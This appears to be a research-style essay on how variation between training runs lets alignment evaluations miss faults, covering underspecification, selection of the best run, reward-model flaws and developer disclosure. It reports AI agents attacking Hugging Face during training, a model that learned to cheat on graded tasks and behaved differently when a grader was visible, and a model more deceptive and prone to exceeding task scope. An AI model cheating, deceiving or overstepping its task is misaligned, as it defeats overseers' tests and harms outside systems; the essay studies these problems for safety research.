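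OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that evaluations are only proxies, because nobody can test a model in every possible situation. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test required respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures.

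If a model can act on the outside world during training, a bad run can also do harm before release, so the worst runs matter even if the developer never ships them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

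Developers also retrain their models often, and tests of the old checkpoint don't cover the new one. Even a small change may matter. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training. Evidence that a recipe gives consistent results would give some reason to trust the next model before its tests are complete.

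### Underspecification

Models that pass the same tests can behave differently in use because the training data and the tests do not fully determine their behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If those models learned different rules, which one the pipeline returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the seed, rather than on which rule is right.

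Suppose a toy filter gives each request the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and refuses if the score is above 0.5. The input $x_1$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, while $x_2$ is 1 if the request contains an alarming word and 0 otherwise. In the training data, every harmful request contains an alarming word and no harmless request does, so $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. The target score is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

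| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.6 and 0 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Final weights | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Harmful request with an alarming word | 1.0, refuses | 1.0, refuses |
| Harmful request in innocent words | 0.8, refuses | 0.2, complies |
| Harmless request with an alarming word | 0.2, complies | 0.8, refuses |

Both runs score perfectly on any test drawn from the same source as the training data. A developer who trained only run A would have a good filter and no sign that the same recipe can also produce run B.

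D'Amour and colleagues looked for this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and then applied stress tests, which use inputs chosen or altered to probe one required behaviour. In all four areas, the retrained models performed equally well on the ordinary test but differed on the stress tests.

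These supervised models had no preference tuning, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in chatbots. Preference tuning looks open to the same problem because preference pairs rank only a few of the possible answers to each prompt, and the DPO loss can be identical whether a model makes preferred answers more or less likely. In the refusal study, models from separate pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different prompts, which is also consistent with the mechanism.

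Disagreement between runs can reveal errors even when nobody has labelled the right answers. Suppose each request has one correct response, either to refuse or to comply, and two models disagree on a share $d$ of requests. On each of those requests, exactly one model is wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates, then

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\;\ge\;\frac d2$$

If two models disagree on 20% of requests, their average error rate must be at least 10%. A developer could run thousands of unlabelled requests through both models and send only the disagreements to human reviewers, who would see behaviour that the standard tests did not determine.

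The weaknesses that comparing runs can uncover depend on how much of the training the developer repeats. Models that share a base model refuse nearly the same prompts, so repeating only the tuning will miss most weaknesses that come from pretraining.

### Runs can agree and all be wrong

The inequality sets no upper limit on errors, because two models that make the same errors never disagree. Similarly, reward models that share an error can agree closely.

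D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the wrong rule performs best on the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model that did as well as possible on such data had to use them, and retraining with another seed would produce another model that relied on the ink.

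Preference data can have flaws of the same kind. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but labellers choose the more flattering one 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the flattering answer a reward advantage of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, instead of the correct value of 0. If a developer repeated the labelling many times, the estimates of this advantage would have an SD of about 0.07 with 1,000 comparisons each and 0.007 with 100,000. More data brings the estimates closer together, but around the wrong value. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the flattering answer rather than the other one by nearly 5,000.

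Alignment tests can miss such a flaw. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed tasks that reward cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It complied with requests it normally refused when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. The experiment doesn't compare repeated runs, but those environments would reward cheating in any rerun. If the model learned the same habit every time, the runs would look highly consistent, and only a test with a visible grader would reveal the fault.

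### When a high variance is tolerable

An unreliable recipe can still be a sound way to produce a good model if the developer can recognise the bad runs. If one run in five fails and the tests catch every failure, the developer needs an average of 1.25 runs to get a good model. If half the runs fail, the average is two. For a small model, repeating runs may cost less than finding a more stable recipe.

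Some failures, such as garbled text or an infinite loss, are easy to recognise, and a model with one of them won't reach users. Others are harder to spot, as with the image generators that lost most of their diversity while earning a normal reward. The developer also has to notice the failure in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes a proposal for live monitoring that detects misaligned actions during training and automatically pauses the run. This would make bad runs more tolerable if it detected the fault and paused the run before the agent did damage.

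### The best of several runs

Developers who train several models can also choose the best one. If $R$ runs have the same expected score and their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be this far above the mean:

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run (SDs) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If a paper compares the best of five runs of a new method with a single run of an equally good baseline, the new method will appear better by 1.16 SDs on average. SimPO's SD in the Mistral experiment was 1.4 points, so the apparent gain there would be 1.6 points.

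Part of the lead is real, because the models do differ, and part is luck in testing. If runs differ with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ and testing adds noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, the best-scoring of five models is really better than the average run by

$$1.16\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}$$

Take a run SD of 2 points and a noise SD of 6 points for one pass over the benchmark.

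| Passes per model | Apparent lead of the best of five (points) | Real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Someone who wants to use the recipe should expect an average run, so the whole apparent lead is misleading for them. A developer who releases the chosen model does benefit from the real lead, but its winning score is still too high, by almost 7 points with a single pass. Testing the model on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased score. Verma mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

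A model chosen for its score on one measure can also be worse on another. If helpfulness and safety correlate at −0.3 across runs, the most helpful of five models will be about 0.35 SDs less safe than average. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together, as they did in the experiment with three DPO seeds, the model that refuses the most harmful requests will probably refuse more harmless ones too.

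Selection also affects the published record in this field, which Verma describes as "the small fraction of runs that worked". If researchers leave out their collapsed runs, readers will see a collapse rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

### From small models to frontier training

The measured SDs may change with model size, although the arithmetic of selection and missed faults does not. Most of the repeated runs in the literature used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and short training, often with stored preference pairs. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are much larger and go through long stages of reinforcement learning in which they write code and use tools. Long online training gives runs more time to drift apart, while larger batches average out more of the noise in each update. Experiments on small models alone can't show which effect is larger.

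Given the cost, frontier developers are unlikely to answer this question by repeating the whole process many times. They may instead reuse one base model for several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to a Wall Street Journal article cited by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to do this after it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next frontier model. Runs that share a base model can't show how much the results would differ with another pretraining run.

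A developer could still learn much with less compute by repeating the full recipe at several smaller model sizes and checking whether the spread between runs at each size predicts the spread at the next. Repeating only the last stage at full size would then show whether the prediction holds for that stage. Neither experiment would rule out a failure that appears only at full size.

Evaluations also become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI warns that more capable models get better at recognising artificial tests. Models from several runs might then behave alike in tests because they all recognise the test, but still behave differently in use.

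### What developers disclose about repeated training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to the Indian Express.

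The highlights thezvi lists include reviews of training data, worst-case stress tests, written dissents, the ability to roll a model back, and analysis of prior runs. The analysis of prior runs comes closest to evidence about variance, but it appears under training environments and grading, so it is probably meant to find faulty tasks. The list does not include retraining a model with a new seed.

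OpenAI says it measures alignment through fixed evaluations, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these methods involves training a model twice. OpenAI also compares evaluation results across model generations and tracks signs of misalignment from step to step within a training run. Neither comparison isolates run-to-run variance, because a new generation differs from the last in its training recipe as well as its random seed, and each step in a run builds on the ones before it.

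It is unclear how many training runs the alignment results in such system cards are based on. Developers could clarify this in a few lines of the system card by reporting how many models they trained with the final recipe, how many they rejected and why they chose the released one.

Reports of individual failures can't fill this gap. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed the scope of its task. Neither OpenAI nor thezvi attributes the difference to the seed, and a single comparison between two models can't show whether chance played a part. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* covers six reports on other misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says these reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

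Outside assessors may soon add to the public evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, separately from whether tests can provoke subversion or whether models have attempted it in internal use. The question about incentives concerns the training procedure, and an assessor can partly answer it by checking the training data and rewards for structural flaws. Apollo will also have access to selected training checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run can show when a behaviour emerged, but Apollo would need checkpoints from repeated runs to tell whether it would emerge again.
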